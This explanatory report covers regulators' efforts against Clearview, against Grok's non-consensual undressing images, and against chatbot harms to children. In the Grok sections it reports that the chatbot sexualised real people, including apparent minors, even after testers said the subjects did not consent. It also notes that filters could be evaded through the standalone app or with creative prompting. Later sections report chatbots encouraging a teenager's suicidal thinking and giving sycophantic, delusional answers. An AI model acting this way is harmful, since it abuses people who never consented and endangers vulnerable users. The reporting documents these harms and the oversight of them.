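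The regulators also ordered Clearview to delete Europeans' data. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, replied that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French, so the company could not identify French residents. He had a point, although the GDPR protects people in the EU whatever their citizenship. But Clearview created this problem by choosing to collect people's faces without knowing who they are. The problem also doesn't explain why Clearview would ignore someone who comes forward. When Solomon asked what data the company held on one of its reporters in the EU, Clearview did not answer.

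### The argument over jurisdiction

After the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said the company had no place of business and no customers in the Netherlands or the EU, and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. Having no office or customers there doesn't by itself exempt Clearview, because the law also covers foreign companies whose use of data is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe. The dispute is about whether Clearview's use of data is related to such monitoring.

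Britain is the only European country where Clearview has challenged the regulator's authority in court. It appealed against the 2022 fine and an order to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the privacy regulator, ruled for the company. The judges accepted that Clearview was within the law's territorial reach, but held that the law did not cover its activities because it worked only for foreign governments, as Biometric Update explains.

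Clearview's argument rested on comity, the principle that one country's law should not intrude on another's sovereign acts. Policing and national security are core sovereign acts, and a British order to delete photographs would limit what police in other countries can search. Any company with no local presence could also object that, if every country can regulate anyone who handles its residents' data, a firm that gathers material from the public web has to obey all the world's privacy laws at once, including contradictory ones and those of repressive governments.

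The Upper Tribunal reversed the ruling in October 2025. Its decision, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), holds that the exclusion covers activities that EU member states kept for themselves when they gave powers to the EU, and does not extend to a private company merely because its work "intersects" with its clients' state functions. The judges also defined monitoring broadly, to include software that collects and sorts people's data for possible later profiling, even if no human is watching. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reports that the judges compared this to CCTV, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording, whether or not anyone reviews the footage. A company can also come under the law because its processing is related to monitoring by its clients.

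Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it on 19–21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out three questions for the court: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing is related to monitoring by its clients, and whether its work for foreign states exempts it. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened on the regulator's side, Clearview loses the whole appeal if the court answers yes to the first question. The group also says Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities. No judgment had come to light by early December 2026.

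The Upper Tribunal seems right that selling to the police doesn't make a company part of the police. Its reading of "monitoring" is more open to challenge, because it could cover other firms that scrape the web and organise what they find about individuals. But the alternative is also unattractive, because people in Britain whose faces are in the database never chose to deal with Clearview, and their own regulator can do nothing for them if only the company's home country can regulate it.

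If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to consider whether the company broke the law, more than four and a half years after the fine. Even if the fine is upheld, Britain may struggle to collect it, as Greece has. Clearview does seem to take the deletion order seriously. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company argued such an order could end its business. If Clearview really can't separate British faces from the rest, it might have to delete far more than the order requires.

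### What Clearview accepted in the United States

Clearview responds very differently in the United States, its home country. In May 2022, the same month as the British fine, it settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had brought in Illinois, where the Biometric Information Privacy Act restricts companies' use of face data. Under the settlement, a permanent court order bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Act. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. According to the Seventh Circuit, Clearview's customers once included private companies, such as the department store chain Macy's, but have been only federal and state agencies and their contractors since the settlement, if not earlier.

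Clearview also negotiated with people across the country who had sued over the same practices. The first talks failed in 2022, partly because the company could not afford a large payment. The parties later agreed that the claimants would get the value of a 23% stake in Clearview if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of its revenue over a set period. The deal put no new limits on what Clearview could do, and 23 state attorneys general opposed it, according to Biometric Update.

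A district judge approved the deal in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw it out on 13 July 2026. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody had represented that last group when the parties divided the money. The judges did not object in principle to the equity stake or to the lack of new limits. The parties must now renegotiate or go to trial.

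Clearview has its headquarters, customers and revenue in the United States, so it could lose its business by ignoring an American court. Even there, it gave up only part of that business. The Seventh Circuit thought it unlikely that the company would ever agree to a settlement that "surrendered its business model", and police can still search the database. Clearview's finances also make its European record a little harder to interpret. A start-up that couldn't fund a large American settlement probably couldn't have paid €95.7 million either, but a lack of money doesn't explain why it left official letters unanswered.

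### Where regulators can apply pressure

Regulators can enforce an order most easily against a company with staff, assets or revenue in their country. Greece's tax authority would normally collect a privacy fine, but it has no Clearview assets to seize. It also cannot easily ask an American court for help. According to a 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which Solomon cites, many countries, including the United States, do not recognise foreign administrative penalties as binding.

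To close this gap, the GDPR requires most foreign companies it covers to appoint a representative in the EU. Clearview never appointed one. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 for several violations, including appointing its representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The rule works poorly against a company determined to stay away, because regulators can more easily reach a firm that appoints a representative, even late, than one that never does.

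Regulators can also reach a foreign company through app stores. Apple and Google have large businesses in Italy and South Korea and can't disregard the authorities there, so a developer that needs their stores is open to pressure even if it has no local office. But removing an app stops new downloads without closing the website, and DeepSeek has so far preferred losing the Italian market to answering the Garante's questions. Clearview doesn't need an app store, because it gathers photographs from the open web and sells directly to agencies elsewhere.

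Shutting a company out of a market also protects people much better in DeepSeek's case than in Clearview's. Italians who can't use DeepSeek's chatbot don't send it any prompts, so the company's departure from Italy largely dealt with the regulator's concern about its users. Clearview can hold millions of Europeans' faces without having any European customers, and its absence from Europe is its main defence for carrying on.

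European authorities have therefore looked for other people to hold responsible. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could be heavily penalised for using Clearview, and began examining whether its directors are personally liable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Some privacy violations are crimes in Austria, and a criminal case would let prosecutors use EU-wide procedures against individuals. Clearview's executives could then be arrested if they travelled to Europe, which might worry them more than another fine. Prosecutors have not announced any charges.

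## Grok's undressing images: one product, many regulators

Clearview can ignore European regulators because all it needs from Europe is photographs that are already online. X, Elon Musk's social network, depends on users and advertisers in the countries whose officials object to it, so it couldn't stay away when its chatbot, Grok, began publicly posting images that undressed strangers at the end of 2025. In January 2026, authorities in Asia, Europe and the Americas objected to the feature. X and its sister company xAI, which makes Grok, announced two sets of restrictions within a week. Both were partial, and people could still make the images elsewhere in the product.

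### What Grok did, and how often

Grok has an account on X, and users can give it instructions by replying to a post. In late December 2025, X launched a feature for altering photographs and videos. A user who saw a picture of a woman could now tell Grok to change her clothes, and Grok would post the result in the same conversation, where she and her followers could see it. Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* describes one user asking for "a very transparent mini-bikini" and Grok replacing the woman's clothes with a flesh-coloured two-piece. The article also carries a Reuters count from early January, which found at least 21 such requests that Grok had carried out in full. Most of the people targeted were young women.

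Other websites already offered this kind of editing, but people had to go looking for them. Grok did it for free on a large social network and posted the edited pictures there. At the peak, people used it this way thousands of times an hour, according to industry watchdogs cited in Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

The most widely quoted total comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children, in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, according to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI Allow Grok to Enable Digital Sexual*. The group classified a random sample of about 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted, then scaled up the results. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized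 Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used the CCDH's estimate and a separate one by The New York Times to give a more cautious figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

These numbers are only good enough to show the scale. The estimate for children corresponds to about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction, and the researchers had to judge ages by eye or by software. "Sexualised" covers bikinis and underwear as well as nudity. The CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't separate edited photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million showed real people who had not agreed, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

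### January 2026, objection by objection

Officials reacted within days. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, told reporters "This is not spicy. This is illegal", according to Fortune (2026). He was alluding to Grok's "Spicy" mode, which allows sexual content. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes governments requesting internal data, proposing new rules and threatening to suspend X and Grok. The main objections that month, with the company's next known move after each, were:

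| Date in 2026 | Objection | The company's next move | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India sent X a notice with a 72-hour deadline | Warned users that it would punish those who made illegal content | Everything |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacted X and set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation | On 9 January, limited image generation on X to paying subscribers | Undress people on X by subscribing, or in Grok's own app and website without paying |
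| 10–12 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation | On 14 January, barred Grok's public account from undressing real people, with further limits in some countries | Make the images privately in many places |
| 16 January | California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter | No new restriction announced | As before |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened formal proceedings | No new restriction announced | As before |

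The first change came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and the second came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and three days after the second national block. That timing suggests that regulators had some effect, but the headlines were harshest in the same two weeks, so we can't separate the two influences. Authorities with at least as much power objected later, and no comparable announcement followed. X may have felt that it had done enough once the public outcry eased.

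### What the company said

X first put the responsibility on its users. At the start of January, its Safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X was still referring journalists to that statement when Ofcom opened its case, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Punishing users is reasonable but incomplete, because Grok made these pictures and posted them from X's own account, and X could have stopped it without identifying any offenders.

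Musk's personal response was less restrained. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that during the wave Musk laughed at the altered images and praised the growth in X's user numbers. When British ministers raised the possibility of blocking X, he accused them of wanting an excuse for censorship.

The censorship charge has some force against the most drastic remedy, blocking X, which would cut off a great deal of lawful speech. Ofcom itself cited the effect on freedom of expression as a reason not to seek such orders routinely. The charge has much less force against the regulators' demand that a company stop its own software from undressing people in images without their consent. X conceded most of that demand for its public account a few days later, and other companies' chatbots already refused such requests.

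Musk has also defended a more limited position, saying Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). A company can sensibly offer such content. The difficulty for xAI is stopping a system that readily draws imaginary naked people from undressing real people in photographs.

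### What the two sets of restrictions covered

On 9 January, Grok announced on X that "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers" (Nolan, 2026). The limit applied to most X users, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the standalone Grok app still generated images without a subscription. Subscribers to X kept the whole feature. Futurism pointed out that they could still use it to undress people in images, and that Grok's website continued to produce far more graphic material for free.

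A paywall limits abuse somewhat, because fewer people can join in on impulse and the company has payment details for those who do. It was still an odd response to this objection, which was to the images themselves, because paying users could still make them.

The restrictions of 14 January went further. Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026) reports that they applied to paying users too, and that X said they would prevent Grok from undressing images of real people. But they were narrower than the headlines suggested. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, which carries a later Reuters investigation, reports that X blocked Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts and added further restrictions in unspecified jurisdictions "where such content is illegal".

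The second part is an unusually vague geoblock. Ordinary geoblocks name the country, so a regulator or user there can check them. X instead left itself to decide where an edited picture of a woman in underwear was illegal. National laws on this differ and are changing quickly. In Britain, for example, it became a crime on 6 February to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. Before then, the law covered sharing such images of adults but not making them.

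### How the blocks ended

Indonesia and Malaysia had the quickest means of applying pressure, because they could cut off access without waiting for an investigation. The Philippines also blocked Grok. (Some outlets described the Indonesian and Malaysian measures as bans on X itself, but Reuters refers to blocks on Grok.)

The blocks were short. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs in the second half of January, after X announced its restrictions. Malaysia's regulator said X had put additional safety measures in place. Indonesia lifted its block at the start of February, after X sent a letter describing the steps it was taking. It made access conditional on X keeping to those steps. Ofcom called X's January announcement "a welcome development", while the European Commission said only that it would assess the changes carefully.

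The Commission's caution looks better in hindsight. If any of the three governments tested Grok thoroughly before restoring access, the results haven't been made public, and Malaysian and Philippine officials did not respond when Reuters asked about its own findings. The governments may still have got what they needed, since a geoblock could have protected people in Malaysia from Malaysian users without changing anything for users in London. None of the published tests from that month used accounts in Southeast Asia. But a national geoblock doesn't stop users in other countries from editing a photograph of a Malaysian woman.

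### What outsiders found when they tested Grok

Grok's public account did improve. AI Forensics, a European research group, analysed 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January and found that around half showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). New filters probably contributed to the fall, because a paywall would be expected to cut the number of images more than the proportion that were sexualised. Most of the fall also seems to have happened before X announced the second set of restrictions, so the company was probably tightening Grok for several days without saying so.

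AI Forensics, working with the magazine WIRED, found that people could use Grok's app and website to make much more explicit images than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding sexualised material that appeared to show minors. In mid-January the Guardian used the standalone app to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and could then post the videos on X with no sign of moderation. A determined user could therefore get around X's limit on its public account by making the picture in the app and uploading it by hand.

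Reuters ran the most systematic test. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up stories in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented to the changes. Some prompts added that the person was shy or had suffered abuse.

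| Round | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 first-round cases where Grok complied, reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that they meant to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a male colleague had been abused as a child and definitely didn't consent, and Grok produced pictures of him covered in oil and wearing a small bikini. It made more after the reporter said that the man had seen the pictures and was crying.

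Grok also seldom told users that a request was inappropriate. It did so for only seven of the 24 prompts that failed to produce a sexualised image across both rounds. For the other 17, it did not answer, gave a generic error, or generated an image of someone else.

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. With so few prompts, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The first round also began on the day X announced its restrictions, so only the second is a clean measure of Grok with them in place. In that round, two-thirds of the requests still succeeded.

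In X's defence, Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts in its test, and many of the pictures may have been legal where the reporters were. X had also promised to clean up Grok's public posts, and Reuters confirmed that Grok was no longer posting such images publicly in large numbers. But OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama were given the same or nearly the same prompts and refused all of them. When Reuters sent xAI detailed questions, the company repeatedly sent back a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

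Other tests found gaps in the filters. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Grok would still undress men and that users could get around the safeguards with creative prompting. A filter that treats men and women differently seems designed to block the kind of images that had been in the news, rather than to enforce a rule about consent.

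By June the problem had eased but was still serious. According to IBTimes UK, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Neither company answered WIRED's questions, but the material disappeared soon afterwards. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that fewer such images were appearing on X. Users on some deepfake forums complained about the tighter rules, which is decent evidence that the rules had some effect.

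WIRED's search can't show how common the problem was, because Grok keeps images private by default and the site hides the dates of public ones. When the magazine tried problematic prompts on other systems, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them, while Gemini refused one and carried out another. Google's mixed result suggests that this kind of filtering is not trivial even for a company that tries, but it doesn't explain the gap between Grok and the other systems in January.

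### Why the app was harder to reach than the public account

X made its largest changes where Ofcom had the clearest authority. The Online Safety Act covers posts on X but excludes much of what a chatbot makes for one person in private, so Ofcom announced in February 2026 that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It could consider only a separate case against xAI over age checks, because the app might be publishing pornography.

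No public evidence shows that X planned its restrictions around this gap. Victims and journalists saw the pictures on the public account, so any company would start there. Whatever its intent, X could satisfy much of the British objection without changing the part of the product that produced the most explicit images.

Privacy law fits the app better because it applies to the handling of a person's photograph whether or not anyone else sees the result. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator that had fined Clearview, opened an investigation into X and xAI. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful edits. No findings had come to light by early December.

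Canada's privacy commissioner has already concluded that xAI broke Canadian privacy law by launching the tool without "appropriate safeguards from the outset", according to IBTimes UK. The company told him that it had made technical changes to stop users from altering people's clothes and had introduced more proactive checks for offending content. He replied that it had not shown that these safeguards worked. His response was more demanding than Ofcom's welcome in January because it left it to the company to prove that its fix worked, rather than waiting for reporters to find that it didn't.

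### Ofcom's narrower case

Ofcom's investigation has moved slowly since January. The week after opening it, the regulator sent X legally binding requests for information, and more followed. On 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content, such as intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It set aside the parts about children's access to legal pornography without making any finding on them.

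It did so partly because X had fixed a fault in its age gate. Ofcom found that accounts that had not passed an age check could still open pornography on X, though only under specific conditions. X made changes immediately when Ofcom raised this. The fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok.

X's quick repair of its age gate shows that it can work with a regulator when it wants to. But the concession was easy. X already had the gate and presumably wanted it to work, so Ofcom had in effect reported a bug. Restricting what Grok draws is harder because xAI would have to give up something it markets as an attraction.

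Ofcom had promised a further update before the end of the year. No provisional notice had become public by early December, almost 11 months after the investigation began, though Ofcom expects the narrower scope to speed up the case. So far, any changes X has made to Grok in Britain have been voluntary.

### The European Commission and X's risk reports

The Commission is using the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It requires very large platforms such as X to identify the serious risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main issues. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, including the spread of illegal content and harm to women. The other is whether X sent the Commission a special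 risk report before launching features that would significantly change those risks.

The case is an unusually direct test of self-governance because the DSA relies on companies to examine their own products first. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one of them, X acknowledged that child sexual abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread on the platform as a "low risk item".

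Vergnolle rejects the argument, which X could make, that Grok belongs to xAI and is a separate service. She divides Grok into three variants and argues that it is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that the reports have to cover both. That seems clearly right for the account that answers people in public on X, but it is harder to argue for the standalone app, which people can use without visiting X.

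She also cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users, according to an outside estimate. If the staffing figure is accurate, the weak safeguards are not surprising. The omission from the risk reports is more troubling, because noting that an image editor might be misused takes very little staff time.

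Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December 2026. The same day, the Commission published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At that pace, X would receive preliminary findings about Grok in the autumn of 2028. The Commission may well move faster on Grok, where the harm is easier to demonstrate, but a product like this can change many times before a DSA case reaches a decision. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

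### Lawsuits and American attorneys general

The United States had no equivalent of Ofcom or the Commission, and Bloomberg reported in mid-January that Grok was still operating there with little government intervention. State attorneys general filled some of the gap. On 16 January, California's attorney general, who unlike a private party can investigate and sue on the public's behalf, sent X and xAI a letter telling them to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. A group of 35 attorneys general, which may have included California's, also wrote to ask how xAI would prevent such images, including those of people "in bikinis, underwear, revealing clothing, or suggestive poses".

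In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI. Harrison Dupré reports that the states accuse the company of deliberately giving Grok weak safeguards to attract users, and of misleading consumers about safety. Virginia alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". No court has tested these allegations. X responded with a long statement about protecting children, a marked change from the earlier reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

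Money may explain some of that change. In May, before its public share offering, SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok, according to IBTimes UK. In the filing, the company warned that Grok's more permissive modes carried heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It had told reporters much less about the same risk in January, but securities law gives companies strong reasons to be frank with investors.

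Individuals have sued too. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January after users made explicit deepfakes of her. When the British MP Jess Asato publicly criticised Musk and Grok, users responded by having Grok make images of her. She filed a claim in June and later asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, 2026). Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. If she wins, the order would apply to the model's design, which Ofcom can't yet regulate for the standalone app. But it might protect only her, and a filter for one named person is much easier to build than one for everybody.

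xAI has meanwhile gone to court itself. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The lawsuit carries out the threat that X had made in January. It may deter some people, although it leaves open the question in the cases against xAI, which is why Grok produced the images when asked.

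### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU has since added a ban on nudification apps to the AI Act, its main law on AI systems. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). ComplexDiscovery reports that it came in a package signed on 8 July that otherwise mostly gave companies more time, delaying some of the Act's other obligations by up to 16 months.

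Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* lists three prohibited acts: putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making the banned content, using one for that purpose, and selling one without reasonable safety measures to prevent such content. The third matters most for Grok because it applies whatever the system's main purpose. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. The rule applies to the AI system, so a company can't avoid it by moving a feature from a social network to a separate app.

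The EU ban, however, defines the forbidden images fairly narrowly. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On an ordinary reading, a picture of an adult in an opaque bikini falls outside the definition, as would many of the images Grok posted in January. The ban would clearly apply to the depictions of nudity and sexual acts that AI Forensics and WIRED found people making in the app.

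Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are a better answer than vigorously enforcing existing ones. She has a point about the DSA, which already required X to assess Grok before the undressing images appeared. But the new ban lets a regulator test a chatbot's safeguards directly, without first deciding whether the chatbot is part of a social network.

Enforcement will be difficult for the specialised sites. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU on 3 December. One day is too short to judge a law, but Ofcom's trouble collecting fines from small overseas firms suggests that many of these sites will ignore the ban. X and xAI have far more to lose in Europe than these sites do, and anyone with an account can repeat the Reuters test on Grok.

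## Chatbots and children: letters from attorneys general and Congress

California's letter over Grok was one of many that American officials have sent to AI companies, and most of the others are about children. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws, which usually ban unfair or deceptive business practices. They can seek a penalty for each violation, so the total could be large for a chatbot with millions of users.

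In August 2025, 44 attorneys general told AI companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." A letter like this imposes no penalty, but it makes a later lawsuit riskier for the company. The word "knowingly" is important because penalties and damages often depend on whether a company knew about a harm, and a company that has received a written warning can't easily claim it didn't know.

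A state office can also send one letter to a dozen companies, while investigating each of them would take years. A company may therefore reasonably doubt that it will be sued, especially if another company is the one in the news.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines

The August letter resulted from a leak. On 14 August 2025, Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal chatbot rules, which allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta made this first correction before any official had objected.

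Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry the next day. He asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for every draft of the guidelines, a list of the products they covered, and the names of the people responsible, all by 19 September. Meta missed the deadline. It later told Business Insider that it had begun handing over documents after a technical problem. Hawley would have needed his committee's backing to compel an answer.

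The 44 attorneys general wrote on 25 August to about a dozen companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Kwame Raoul of Illinois co-led the group, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). They cited the Meta guidelines and told the companies to keep their chatbots from sexualising or otherwise harming children. They set no deadline and requested no specific technical change, so a company could claim to have complied without doing anything outsiders could check.

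Four days later Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and was limiting which AI characters they could talk to. In October it promised controls that would let parents switch off private chats with characters. In January 2026, shortly before New Mexico's child safety case against the company went to trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters until it had a new version ready. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

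### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, went further than sending letters. On 11 September 2025 it announced orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers for a study without first suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies had 45 days to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits, informed parents, used personal data and made money from keeping users engaged.

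In public, Character.AI said it looked forward to working with the FTC, OpenAI promised to engage constructively and Meta declined to comment. The companies' answers to the agency are confidential. The public may not learn much from them soon, because the FTC took almost four years to publish the results of a similar study of social media that it began in 2020.

The orders required the companies to answer but not to change anything. They may have indirectly prompted some safety testing, since a company that must describe its testing in detail has a reason to start some before the answer is due. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

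### OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction

After OpenAI brought in age verification for Italy in 2023, more than two years passed before it introduced anything comparable elsewhere.

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and said it would introduce parental controls, which it launched on 29 September. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours and turn off features such as voice and image generation. Linked teenagers also get stricter content limits. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs of acute distress.

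OpenAI announced its second measure, age prediction, on 16 September, hours before Adam's father testified at a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is active. It automatically applies the teenage settings to users it classifies as under 18, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI began introducing the system widely on 20 January 2026.

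Age prediction should protect more children than parental controls do. The controls help only if a parent knows about them and the teenager agrees to link accounts and doesn't open another one. Age prediction also covers children whose parents have never heard of it and children who gave a false birth date. Its main drawbacks are wrong guesses and more monitoring of everybody, including adults.

On 5 September, between the lawsuit and the hearing, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the Raine case and other reports of harm, and told it to improve safety for young users. The two officials had unusual leverage because they oversaw the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, which the company was then trying to restructure. They could have held up a deal worth far more than any likely fine. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the company was committed to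 addressing their concerns. The restructuring went ahead in October after OpenAI agreed to conditions that included safety oversight.

### Character.AI's lawsuits and its ban on teenage chat

Character.AI, founded by former Google researchers in 2021, lets people create and talk to AI characters, including romantic partners and imitation therapists. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) summarises her claim that a manipulative chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Families in Texas filed another suit that December, which also named the founders and Google.

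The company expressed sympathy and announced safety changes on the day Garcia sued, including a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline. In December 2024 it introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. In court it argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred claims over what its chatbots wrote. It compared the chatbots to video games and films, whose makers have often defeated similar lawsuits. The comparison is reasonable for fiction that is the same for everyone, but weaker for a character that adapts its answers to one child for months. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

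The first fixes didn't solve the problem. In September 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a test in which adults used accounts registered to children for 50 hours. They recorded 669 interactions they judged harmful, about one every four and a half minutes. The groups were campaigning against the company and used their own definition of harm, but even a much lower rate would have been bad for a product that already had a special model for teenagers.

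On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day, and later lower that limit. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company also said it would estimate users' ages with its own software and outside tools. It called these steps "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. This was accurate, since OpenAI and Meta both kept their main chatbots open to teenagers.

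Legal action over past conduct continued after the ban. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Garcia case and several others on undisclosed terms, and a court dismissed Garcia's case that October. Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January. According to Jones, the state's attorney general alleges that the company failed to get parental consent for children under 13, used what minors told the chatbots to improve its model, and concealed this. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine went to court in May. Italy fined the company in July.

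### The letter on delusional outputs

In December 2025 a coalition of attorneys general sent a much more detailed letter to 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI. It concerned "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning answers that flatter users or reinforce false beliefs, such as that a chatbot is conscious and trapped. The attorneys general linked such answers to deaths, hospital admissions and harm to children, and warned that some of the answers might already break state law.

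They asked for safety tests before release, clear warnings, procedures for withdrawing a dangerous model, and notices to users who had been exposed to harmful answers. They also wanted outside auditors who could examine a model before launch and publish what they found without the company's approval. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to these steps.

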